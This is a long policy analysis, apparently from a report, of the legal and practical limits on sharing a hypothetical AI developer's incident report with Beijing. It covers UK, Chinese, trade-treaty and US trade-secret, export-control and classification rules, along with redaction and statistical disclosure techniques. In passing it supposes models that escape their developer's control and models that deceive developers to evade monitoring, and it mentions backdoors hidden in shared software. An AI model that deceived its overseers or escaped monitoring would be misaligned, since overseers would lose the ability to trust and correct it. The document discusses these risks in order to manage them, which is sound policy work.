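Like Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act, the exemptions in Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 do not themselves forbid disclosure. Section 41 covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if publishing it would give that person grounds to sue. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information that would harm commercial interests, but officials must also consider whether the public interest favours publication.

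Section 27 protects confidential information received from foreign governments, subject to the same public-interest test. British officials could therefore usually refuse to give journalists an incident alert from China, but they could not promise Beijing that it would stay secret.

The institute's agreements with allies focus on general knowledge about AI. The UK and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026 under which their institutes aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks and on good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The UK Government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds that they will share research findings. These aims do not permit either institute to disclose a developer's secrets, so the British institute would still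 have to respect its duty of confidence.

### China's secrecy rules for regulators

Chinese regulators can learn a great deal about developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to tell regulators, on request, the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours.

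China's generative AI rules forbid officials to leak trade secrets they learn through their work or to "illegally provide" them to others. The Data Security Law of 2021 sets a similar rule for government bodies generally. The word "illegally" allows for transfers that another rule permits, as "authorized by law" does in the American Trade Secrets Act. But Chinese officials can find such permission more easily. For example, the Administrative Licensing Law lets agencies disclose an applicant's trade secrets without consent when national security or a major public interest is involved.

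A company would have little chance of stopping an approved transfer. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue government bodies, but courts may not hear cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. A message to Washington through the incident channel would almost certainly count as an act of state. Chinese courts also aren't independent of the Communist Party, so they would be unlikely to block a transfer that its leaders had approved.

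### China's limits on sending information abroad

Chinese law is much stricter with companies and individuals who send information abroad on their own. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids them from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The fine for a company can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. If the FBI asked Alibaba for records of an AI-enabled break-in, Alibaba would need approval from the Chinese authorities before providing them.

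China also restricts reports about software flaws. Rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organization or individual other than the maker of the affected product. Makers must tell the industry ministry about flaws in their own products within two days. Later that year, Alibaba's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used American-maintained software, and reported it to its maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. A Chinese developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in an AI system would therefore have good reason to let Beijing decide whether to tell Americans.

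China's state-secrets law has categories for science and technology, diplomacy and economic development, and could cover information that other countries would treat as commercial. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database about Chinese oil wells. His defenders said the authorities had classified the data only after the sale. Chinese officials could also classify the details of an AI incident, and an official who then shared them without approval could face a long prison sentence.

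### The draft controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

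An incident alert would probably not need an export licence. China's general rules on technology exports cover transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a message that a model has escaped its developer's control does not transfer the technology behind it. The controls could matter more for the wider US-China dialogue. If Chinese engineers gave their American counterparts a restricted method for training or testing agents, officials might treat this as technical cooperation that requires approval.

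### Whether Beijing could reciprocate

China could legally share at least as much as the United States, and probably more. Its leaders could approve a transfer without a new statute, the company's consent or a realistic risk of a lawsuit. Many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so they have fewer secrets that an alert could expose.

Beijing's willingness to send alerts is much less certain. Officials who fear punishment for revealing a state secret may wait for senior approval, and an urgent alert could then arrive too late to be useful. They could also cite secrecy laws to justify sending very little, even though their superiors could lift the restriction. An American negotiator should therefore ask which Chinese office can approve an alert and how quickly, and get the answer in writing before an incident occurs.

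The difference in legal powers could also make exchanges uneven. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to describe the technical cause of each serious incident. China could order its developers to supply the details and then share them. American officials might first need Developer A's consent, and Chinese officials might interpret the delay as bad faith.

### The TRIPS agreement

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) binds the EU, the United Kingdom, China and the United States. Article 39 requires members to let companies prevent others from disclosing or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". Such conduct includes breach of contract and breach of confidence, according to a footnote.

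A government that sent a secret abroad after promising confidentiality might seem to fit that description, but it could reply that preventing a military crisis is not a commercial practice. Article 39 separately limits the disclosure and unfair commercial use of test data that companies must give governments, but only for drugs and agricultural chemicals that contain new chemical substances. TRIPS contains no similar rule for AI developers' test results or incident reports.

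The agreement would also barely help Developer A against its own government. Each member promises to protect the nationals of other members, and only governments can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). If CAISI sent an American company's secret to Beijing, no other country would have an obvious reason to complain. If the secret belonged to a French developer, the EU could bring a case, but it could take years, and the WTO has lacked a working appeals body since 2019.

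Even then, the United States could rely on the security exception in Article 73, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The first ruling on this exception came in 2020, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar and made it difficult for beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, to hire Saudi lawyers to fight piracy of its sports channels.

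The panel of trade judges accepted that there was an emergency and that the restrictions on hiring lawyers could be connected to it. But it found that the exception did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because this had no plausible connection to the country's security. By the same reasoning, the exception might cover sharing technical details that could prevent Chinese retaliation for an apparent cyberattack. It would be unlikely to cover sharing an unrelated training method in the same file, or a routine monthly exchange when there was no emergency.

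### Other trade rules on government secrecy

Some newer trade agreements deal directly with officials who disclose secrets. The one between the United States, Mexico and Canada requires each country to ban officials from disclosing trade secrets without authorization, but only when the officials act outside the scope of their official duties. That ban would apply to an official who sold a secret, but probably not to one who sent it through an approved channel.

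The "Phase One" trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 goes further. China promised to prohibit officials and outside experts from disclosing, without authorization, confidential information that companies submit in legal or regulatory proceedings. It also promised to restrict who could see the information, keep out experts with a financial interest in the result, and punish violations. The United States said that its own measures were equivalent.

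That text could serve as a model for a confidentiality arrangement on AI incidents, since China has already accepted its wording. But as it stands, it would not protect Developer A's report, because the promise concerns information submitted in proceedings, and an American alert to the Chinese foreign ministry would not be part of a proceeding. Because of the word "unauthorized", Chinese leaders could also approve further sharing unless a new arrangement forbade it.

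### Clauses on source code

Several trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand a foreign company's source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids those countries to require access to the code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The 2020 trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a similar rule, and so does a Pacific trade pact between Japan, Australia and other countries, which the UK later joined.

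Each clause has exceptions. The North American agreement lets a regulator or court obtain source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, "subject to safeguards against unauthorized disclosure". The EU-UK agreement has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and some public-safety rules. The Pacific pact's clause covers only mass-market software, excluding software for critical infrastructure.

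These clauses do not bind the United States and China in their dealings with each other, because no agreement between them contains one. The United States has no agreement with the EU that contains one either, so an American developer could not use such a clause to challenge a demand from the AI Office. A British developer could try, and the office would then need to show that an exception applied.

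The source-code clauses in trade agreements may not protect a model's weights, because source code is text that programmers or AI systems write, while weights are numbers set by training. The Commission's July 2026 rules list access to source code and access to weights separately. A company could argue that weights express an algorithm, but the North American clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code.

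The clauses also deal with how a government obtains code, and none expressly regulates its transfer to another government. But the North American exception allows a government to obtain code only subject to safeguards. If Canada obtained an American developer's source code for a safety investigation and gave it to China without a legal basis, the United States could argue that Canada had broken that condition. Canada would have a better defence if its law authorized the transfer and China had agreed to protect the code. A warning about an incident would seldom need to include source code.

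## What blocks a transfer to a rival when trade-secret law does not?

If Developer A gave CAISI written permission to send all six fields of its report to Beijing, the Trade Secrets Act would no longer block the transfer. Officials would probably still withhold the training method and the data-centre location, because both could help a rival catch up with American companies or attack them. They might also have to withhold the test score if it came from a classified government test. Export controls include an exception for transfers by the government, so they would block less than one might expect.

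### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, restrict sending certain goods, software and "technology" abroad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, in tangible or intangible form. An official can therefore export technology by describing it over the telephone. The regulations do not apply to published information.

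Most of Developer A's report would not help anyone build anything, so only the training method is likely to count as technology. The method would normally need a licence only for certain recipients, such as a Chinese military intelligence agency. But it teaches a model to attack computers, and since 2022 the United States has also controlled technology for developing "intrusion software". That control exempts information needed to respond to a cyber incident. The exemption could cover traces of the intruder, but probably not the method, because Chinese engineers would not need it to respond.

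Even if the method is controlled, CAISI might be able to send it without a licence, because the regulations have an exception for transfers that a federal agency makes for its own official use or to carry out a legally authorized programme with a foreign government. The exception does not permit anything that a statute forbids, so the Trade Secrets Act would still apply if Developer A had not consented. A company that sent the same information directly to Beijing could not use the exception, so export controls would matter more if the two governments asked their laboratories to exchange threat information themselves.

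Model weights briefly had their own entry on the control list. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A-5 would have been above that threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

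The rule nevertheless stayed legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS removed the entry for weights on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The repeal makes little difference to incident alerts, which do not need to include weights.

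The Commerce Department can still restrict a company's model by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. No export control had applied to them before, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

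The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. One of Anthropic's customers has sued. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress that the department did not need to consult other agencies first (S&P Global, 2026). If Developer A planned to share details of A-5 with a Chinese laboratory, the department could try to stop it with a similar letter.

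### Classification

Under a 2009 executive order, the government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls that information and an authorized official finds that disclosure could be expected to damage national security. Developer A's own test score would be hard to classify because the company produced it and still controls it.

A score from the government's cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 is different because the tests are classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is also classified, and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Even telling Beijing whether A-5 had crossed the threshold could be a problem, because Chinese analysts could combine several such answers with published scores to estimate the threshold.

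The rules for nuclear weapons information are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. If Developer A tested whether A-5 could help design a nuclear weapon and the model gave a correct answer, the company might not be allowed to share its own test records.

An official needs specific authorization from the President or the head of the official's agency to give classified information to a foreign government's representative. Without it, the official can go to prison for up to ten years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Normally the agency that classified the information must also agree, so CAISI could not release a National Security Agency score on its own. In an emergency, agency heads may disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible to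 see it when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. They must disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible.

The President has much more freedom to share classified information. In May 2017, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence from an ally. Many officials were alarmed, but lawyers generally accepted that he had the power to, because the classification system rests mainly on presidential orders. The Trade Secrets Act, however, is a statute, so a President cannot simply waive it. Trade-secret law may therefore limit a President who wants to warn Beijing more than classification does, although classification is the stricter limit for a CAISI official.

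### What a rival could learn

A legal transfer may still be unwise. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

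The researchers compared four areas of research and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims than on infrastructure or evaluations, which test what models can do. Their judgements concern joint research rather than incident alerts, but much of the reasoning also applies to Developer A's report.

For example, the way a company obtained a test score can be more sensitive than the score. Testers use elicitation techniques to get the best performance out of a model. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. If Developer A's report explained how its testers reached 71 out of 100, Chinese developers could use the same technique to make their own models more capable. A state that wanted a better model for cyberattacks could also use a detailed test to measure its progress.

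Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors who visit a data centre to check its computing power could also learn what security systems are installed. A written report can reveal similar information. Developer A's report shows that the intruder reached the company's notes but got no files out, so a reader could infer which defences failed and which held. The researchers think that companies must keep their specific security measures confidential, though governments could still work together on general standards for protecting weights.

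They are more optimistic about incident reporting. Countries could agree on what counts as an incident and on who should receive which details. The United States has also shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

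### Accusations of Chinese theft

American officials would make these decisions while accusing China of stealing AI technology. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese Embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The State Department also asked American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

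The three agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that since 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

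If the accusations are true, Chinese developers badly want to know how American models work. But distillation uses the answers a model gives its users, so the accusations are weak evidence of what Chinese ministries would do with information they received in confidence. The accusations could still have a large political effect, because an official who approved sending a training method to Beijing would have to explain to Congress why the government was giving away what it had accused China of stealing.

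### Whether developers would report less

A developer that expects its data to reach a rival can give its own government less. The federal testing framework that companies agreed to at a White House meeting is voluntary, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Where reporting is compulsory, as in California, the law may require only a short statement, so Developer A could report only the date and kind of incident.

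No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it would report less for this reason. But Lim and Kok report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger". A company whose leaders believe this has a reason to withhold technical details even if it trusts its own government.

Other voluntary schemes suggest that people care who receives their reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential system for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the system the next year and began removing names from reports before sharing them. NASA has since received more than two million reports. The nuclear industry institute whose safety reports the D.C. Circuit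 protected in 1992 had given them to the regulator on condition that the regulator not share them without consent.

Microsoft's experience is closer to the Chinese case. Microsoft gives security firms early details of flaws in its software so they can protect their customers. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese firm for leaking some of these details. In August 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those firms now receive a more general description when Microsoft releases the fix. Developer A might respond to foreign sharing similarly, by continuing to report but in less detail. None of these examples shows how much information the American government would lose from an AI incident channel.

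The government can also pressure companies that disclose too little. When Lutnick partly lifted the export restrictions on June 26, he noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Other developers may cooperate to avoid a similar order. But the restrictions had followed a warning to officials about a way around the models' safeguards, so companies could also conclude that they should keep quiet about weaknesses.

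### The six fields

The table compares trade-secret law, as it applies without Developer A's consent, with the obstacles that would remain if the company agreed.

| Field | Trade-secret law without consent | Other obstacles | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and kind of incident | Weak, especially if the company is not named | Could alert the intruder if the rival was behind the theft | Security, if the rival is a suspect; otherwise neither is a serious limit |
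| Model name | Probably protects it until launch | Very few | Trade-secret law |
| Training compute | Probably protects an exact, unpublished figure | Gives some idea of the model's capabilities | Trade-secret law |
| Dangerous-capability score | Probably protects an unpublished score | Classification, if the score comes from the government's cyber test | Trade-secret law for the company's own score; classification for the government's |
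| Training method | Clearly protects it | Possible export controls; could improve the rival's models and cyberattacks | Trade-secret law, though security concerns would probably be enough to stop the transfer |
| Data-centre location | May protect the fact that the building holds A-5 | Helps spies or saboteurs choose a target | Security |

The security risk of sharing is hardest to judge for the date and kind of incident, which are the details Beijing would most need. An alert is most useful in the first few hours, but investigators may take weeks to work out who was behind a break-in, and their conclusion may itself be classified. American officials might therefore have to decide whether to send an alert before they knew whether the Chinese government was the thief or another potential victim.

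## Which redacted, summarized or aggregated reports could be shared?

The US government could probably send Beijing a version of Developer A's report without the company's consent if that version contained no protected information and gave the reader no way to work it out. A short alert with the date and kind of incident, and only broad categories for the rest, could meet those conditions. Even combined figures for several developers can reveal one company's data, because so few companies train frontier models that a reader who roughly knows the others' figures can sometimes calculate the undisclosed one.

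### The legal test

An official who removes everything the Trade Secrets Act protects does not need a statute to authorize sharing the rest. Similarly, FOIA requires an agency that withholds part of a record to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret part.

Deleting the secret may not be enough, though. A court could read the Act's ban on disclosure "to any extent" to cover a statement that lets someone calculate the secret. Suppose an official told Beijing that Developer A had used three times as much computing power as California's threshold for a frontier model. Anyone could look up the threshold and calculate the figure, 3 × 10²⁶, even though the official never stated it.

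The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), under which chemical companies report to the EPA, explicitly addresses the risk of inference. According to the U.S. Code, the agency may disclose manufacturing volumes as exact combined figures, but must use ranges if the exact figures "would reveal confidential information". It may also disclose a general description of a manufacturing process. The EPA cannot use Exemption 4 to refuse requests for information in these forms. Congress has written no such rule for AI, so CAISI would have to defend each version separately.

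The glossary in *Statistical Disclosure Control*, from the Dutch statistics office (CBS), distinguishes exact disclosure from approximate disclosure, in which a reader can estimate a value closely. Developer A's lawyer would say that approximate disclosure counts as disclosing the secret, since a competitor that knows the compute figure to within 5% has little need for the exact number. A government lawyer could reply that the official revealed only harmless facts and the reader used their own knowledge to infer the secret. That reply is weaker if the official had good reason to expect the recipient to have that knowledge.

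American statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. Guidance in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* aims for a "very small" risk of revealing an identifiable business's information, not zero risk. It also notes that the duty of confidentiality can apply to sending data to another agency as well as to publishing it.

### Redaction

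TSCA offers a quick way to prepare a redacted report. Under the EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), a company that attaches a document containing secrets must also supply a "sanitized copy" for the public. On most standard forms, the company ticks a checkbox beside each field it claims as confidential, and software can then produce the public copy by leaving out those fields.

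An AI incident form could have a similar checkbox for foreign sharing. When Developer A filed its report, the software would produce a version for Beijing in seconds, so CAISI would not need to negotiate over redactions.

Companies might tick every box to claim that everything is confidential. TSCA discourages this by making a company certify, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. The company must also justify most claims when it makes them. Except for claims about a chemical's identity, the EPA generally reviews one in four submissions that contain claims needing justification. Such reviews would come too late for an urgent alert, so the form could have no checkbox for the date and kind of incident.

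Companies are also mainly responsible for updating their public copies when a claim expires or the agency rejects it. The agency reasons that the company best understands what it meant to protect. This is probably even truer of AI. A CAISI official might see nothing sensitive in a line about how a model is trained, but one of Developer A's engineers would immediately recognize it as a secret.

Careless redaction can reveal what it was meant to hide. In 2023, the court hearing the FTC's case against Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision posted scanned Sony documents in which someone had covered figures with a marker pen. Readers could still make out the numbers, including what Sony had spent on two games. Even a solid black bar can reveal information, because its length and the words around it narrow down the hidden text. Typing an alert into a blank form is safer than blacking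 out parts of the company's report.

### Ranges

A range hides a number while still giving its rough size. Developer A's compute figure, for example, could become "between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations".

The government should set the ranges before it sees any company's data. If an official chose a range to fit each number, such as "2.5 to 3.5 × 10²⁶", the recipient could guess that the true value lay in the middle. Changing the ranges between alerts can also help the recipient narrow down the figure. If one alert put it between 1 and 4 × 10²⁶ and the next put it between 2.8 and 10 × 10²⁶, the recipient would know it was between 2.8 and 4 × 10²⁶.

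### Generic names

The EPA's rules on chemical names show how to disguise a description. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret must supply a generic name that the agency can publish. The EPA's *Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identities* (1985) gives the example of an imaginary substance, "hydrogenated palm-oil fatty acids, esters with D-mannitol, ethoxylated". The company can delete "palm-oil" to hide the source of the oil, or write "modified palm-oil fatty acids" to hide the hydrogenation. A chemist can still tell what kind of substance it is from either name.

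Under these guidelines, a company normally masked one part of the name and had to justify in writing any further masking. When companies sought to list new chemicals, the EPA found most of their proposed names too generic and worked out more specific ones with them. Chemical Processing's *EPA Covers Confidential Chemicals* explains that the agency replaced the guidelines in 2018, after Congress required generic names to describe a chemical's structure "as specifically as practicable" without revealing its protected features.

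It is harder to mask part of a training method. Developer A's method is practice on attack scenarios that a second model writes and grades. An official could try three generic versions:

| Generic version | What it hides | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on tasks that a second model writes and grades | The subject of the tasks | Most of the valuable idea |
| Practice on attack scenarios | The role of the second model | That Developer A trains its models on cyberattacks |
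| A reinforcement-learning method | Almost everything specific | Very little, since many developers say they use reinforcement learning |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. Only the vaguest version in the table resembles the general process descriptions that TSCA lets the EPA disclose. Those descriptions can include information that companies customarily share within their industry. A company can usually hide one part of a chemical name and leave the others, because each part states a separate fact. A training method may be harder to redact, because it may be a single idea and an engineer can sometimes guess the whole from half of it.

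### Summaries on a fixed template

The EU has a public form that lets AI developers describe their training data without giving away the details. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the most detail about data that is already public:

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
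| Large public datasets | Names and links | Their exact share of the training data |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | That it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images or other media | Who the rightsholders are |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Web pages | The crawlers used, the collection period and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other domain names and the individual pages |
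| Data generated by AI | The general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market | How exactly the developer used it |

The form also uses very broad ranges. A developer reports the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so competitors learn almost nothing when a frontier developer reports the top range.

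The main advantage of a template is that regulators decide in advance what to ask. The European Commission consulted developers, copyright holders and others before it decided how to balance openness and secrecy, so officials do not have to decide again for every model. An incident template could include questions about what happened, when, whether the danger is over and what other countries should look for. An official who answered those four questions would be less likely to reveal a training method than one who summarized the company's file without a template.

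Even a broad summary can expose part of a secret. If Developer A put A-5 on the European market, it would have to state whether it had trained the model on another model's outputs, which include AI feedback in reinforcement learning. It would also have to name the second model if that model was on the market, or provide some information about it if not. The company could still keep the attack scenarios and the grading system to itself. But it could no longer claim that its use of a second model was secret, so an American official could mention it to Beijing.

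The European summaries would rarely help in an emergency. A developer does not have to publish one until it puts the model on the European market, and the form covers training data rather than incidents. Chinese officials can already read them online.

### Anonymized annual reports

California will soon test whether a government can report on AI incidents without identifying the companies. SB 53, a state law, requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a report every year, starting in 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state's Attorney General must produce a similar report on warnings from developers' employees.

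Neither report may include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Both go to the Legislature and the Governor, and SB 53's public-records exemption does not mention either report. A Chinese diplomat could therefore probably obtain a copy the same way a Californian journalist could, and no federal official would have to decide whether to send it.

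Incident reports will be hard to anonymize because there will probably be few incidents. If California records one fatal incident in a year, newspapers will probably have named the developer before the report appears, and readers could match any new detail to that company. The office could avoid this by combining several years or giving only a count, but SB 53 does not set a minimum number of incidents per report.

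A count can also reveal something about every company in a group. If a summary showed that all five developers that filed reports had lost control of a model, readers would know what had happened at each of them. A count of zero would be just as revealing, because readers would know that none of the five had lost control of one.

Annual reports arrive too late to stop an intruder, but they can show which problems recur. If a Chinese regulator learned of several cases in which models had deceived their developers to escape monitoring, it could tell Chinese developers to test for the same behaviour.

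### A sanitized version of Developer A's report

The table applies these techniques to each of the six fields.

| Field | Original entry | Sanitized entry | What Beijing loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and kind of incident | October 14, 2026; attempted theft of model weights, in which the intruder got no files out | October 14, 2026; unsuccessful attempt to steal model weights | Whether the intruder took anything else |
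| Model name | A-5, a model not yet on sale | A frontier model | Any way to connect this alert with later news about A-5 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | A closer idea of how large the model is |
| Dangerous-capability score | 71 out of 100 on a test of carrying out cyberattacks | Left out | A measure of the harm a thief could have done with the model |
| Training method | Practice on attack scenarios that a second model writes and grades; the intruder opened notes describing it | The intruder opened internal technical documents | What the intruder may have learned |
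| Data-centre location | A site near Columbus, Ohio | A site in the United States | Very little, unless someone physically broke in |

The alert can keep the exact date, since it has little commercial value. An engineer in Shanghai who knows the day can search one day of network records for the same intruder instead of a whole month's. American officials might still give only the month for security reasons if they suspected the Chinese government of the theft.

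Removing the model's name makes follow-up messages harder to link to earlier ones. If a second intruder targeted A-5 in November, Chinese officials could not tell whether the two alerts concerned the same model. The EPA solves a similar problem by giving each confidential chemical a five-digit number. A number would work for A-5 too, but only for a while, because each new alert would add facts about the numbered model, and a careful reader might match those facts to A-5 once Developer A launched it.

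Beijing learns almost nothing new from the compute entry, because a reader who knows California's threshold can already infer it from the words "frontier model". An official could delete the field without making the alert less useful.

Replacing the score with a range, such as "between 67 and 100", would hide the exact result. But the range would mean little unless the alert also named the test, which might reveal to competitors how Developer A measures cyber skills. If the score came from the government's classified tests, even the range could be classified. Saying that the model had "significant cyber capabilities" would avoid both problems, but Beijing would probably assume that about any new frontier model.

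With these changes, the whole alert could read: "On October 14, 2026, an intruder tried and failed to steal the weights of a frontier AI model from a site in the United States. The intruder opened internal technical documents."

Before sending the alert, an official should check it as a whole as well as field by field. Several companies might fit each of the clues "American developer", "unreleased model" and "high score on cyberattacks", but perhaps only one fits all three. The short text above leaves out the last two clues, but a reader would still have a fair chance of guessing Developer A's name because there are so few candidates. A correct guess would link the company to a failed break-in but would not reveal any of its technology.

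Chinese engineers would get more help from details that Developer A's report does not contain, such as the internet addresses the intruder used and copies of any malicious software. These details describe the intruder rather than the company's products, so they are unlikely to be trade secrets. Developer A could argue that its security staff collected them and kept them private, but it would still have to show that they were commercial. The details might also reveal how the company detected the break-in. The incident form should therefore have a separate field for them, which the company could fill in with foreign recipients in mind.

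### Combined figures for several developers

The government could share a total for several developers instead of one developer's number. This could be useful if the United States and China wanted to compare how much computing power their industries were using. Statistical agencies often publish totals like this, for example the sales of all the steelmakers in a region, and they have worked out when a total reveals one company's figure.

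One common test is the p% rule. The threat it addresses comes from inside the group. Suppose that T is the total, x₁ is the largest company's figure and x₂ is the second largest. The second-largest company can subtract its own figure from the total, which leaves the largest company's figure plus everyone else's. If everyone else's figures are small, the result is close to x₁. The total is therefore unsafe if

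T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The agency chooses p, the smallest error allowed in the estimate, as a percentage of the true value. Agencies usually keep p secret, because knowing it can help outsiders narrow down the hidden figures. The examples below use p = 15 and measure training compute in units of 10²⁵ operations.

| Developers' figures | Total | Left after removing the two largest | 15% of the largest | Result |
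|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, 5 | 95 | 5 | 7.5 | Unsafe |
| 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 100 | 30 | 6 | Safe |

In the group of three, the second developer subtracts its 40 from 95 and estimates its rival's figure at 55. The true figure is 50, so the estimate is only 10% too high. In the group of five, if Developer A is the company with 30, it can subtract that from 100 and learn that the largest developer used at most 70, which is far above the true 40.

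Official rules can give different results for the same total. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *DataLab Safe Researcher Training* requires the largest contributor to supply less than 50% of a total and the two largest to supply less than 67%. The group of five would fail because its two largest developers supply 70%. An agency that wants to be able to defend a total in court should probably apply both rules and follow the stricter result.

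### What the recipient already knows

The p% rule assumes that the curious company knows only its own figure and the total, but a rival government may know much more. Suppose that Beijing has estimated the figures of the four smaller developers in the group of five to within 5%. Together they used 60 units, so Beijing's estimate of their combined figure is off by at most 3. By subtracting that estimate from the total of 100, Beijing can work out the largest developer's figure of 40 to within 3 units, or 7.5%, even though the total passed the p% rule.

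A stricter test allows for such knowledge. *Technical Notes*, an appendix to the American guidance, describes a general formula that covers both the p% rule and a "pq-ambiguity" rule, in which q stands for how accurately others can already estimate each company's figure. For a foreign government that belongs to no company in the group, the same reasoning makes a total unsafe if

(q/100) × (T − x₁) < (p/100) × x₁

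With q = 5, the left side is 3 and the right side is 6, so the total of 100 is unsafe. It would be safe only if Beijing's estimates could be wrong by 10% or more.

Public estimates of training compute are much rougher than that. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model. Analysts base such estimates on what they know about a company's chips and how long and how efficiently it ran them, and the results can easily be off by a factor of two. If Beijing's estimates for the four smaller developers could be 50% too high or too low, it would know only that they had together used between 30 and 90 units. The largest developer's figure could then be anywhere from 10 to 70, so Beijing would learn very little about it from the total.

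However, a foreign intelligence service may know more than the public does, and American officials may not know how much more. Some developers also publish their own figures. If the four smaller developers did so, Beijing could calculate the fifth developer's figure exactly from the total. The four might publish years after the government had shared the total, when it could no longer take the total back.

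### Totals that change over time

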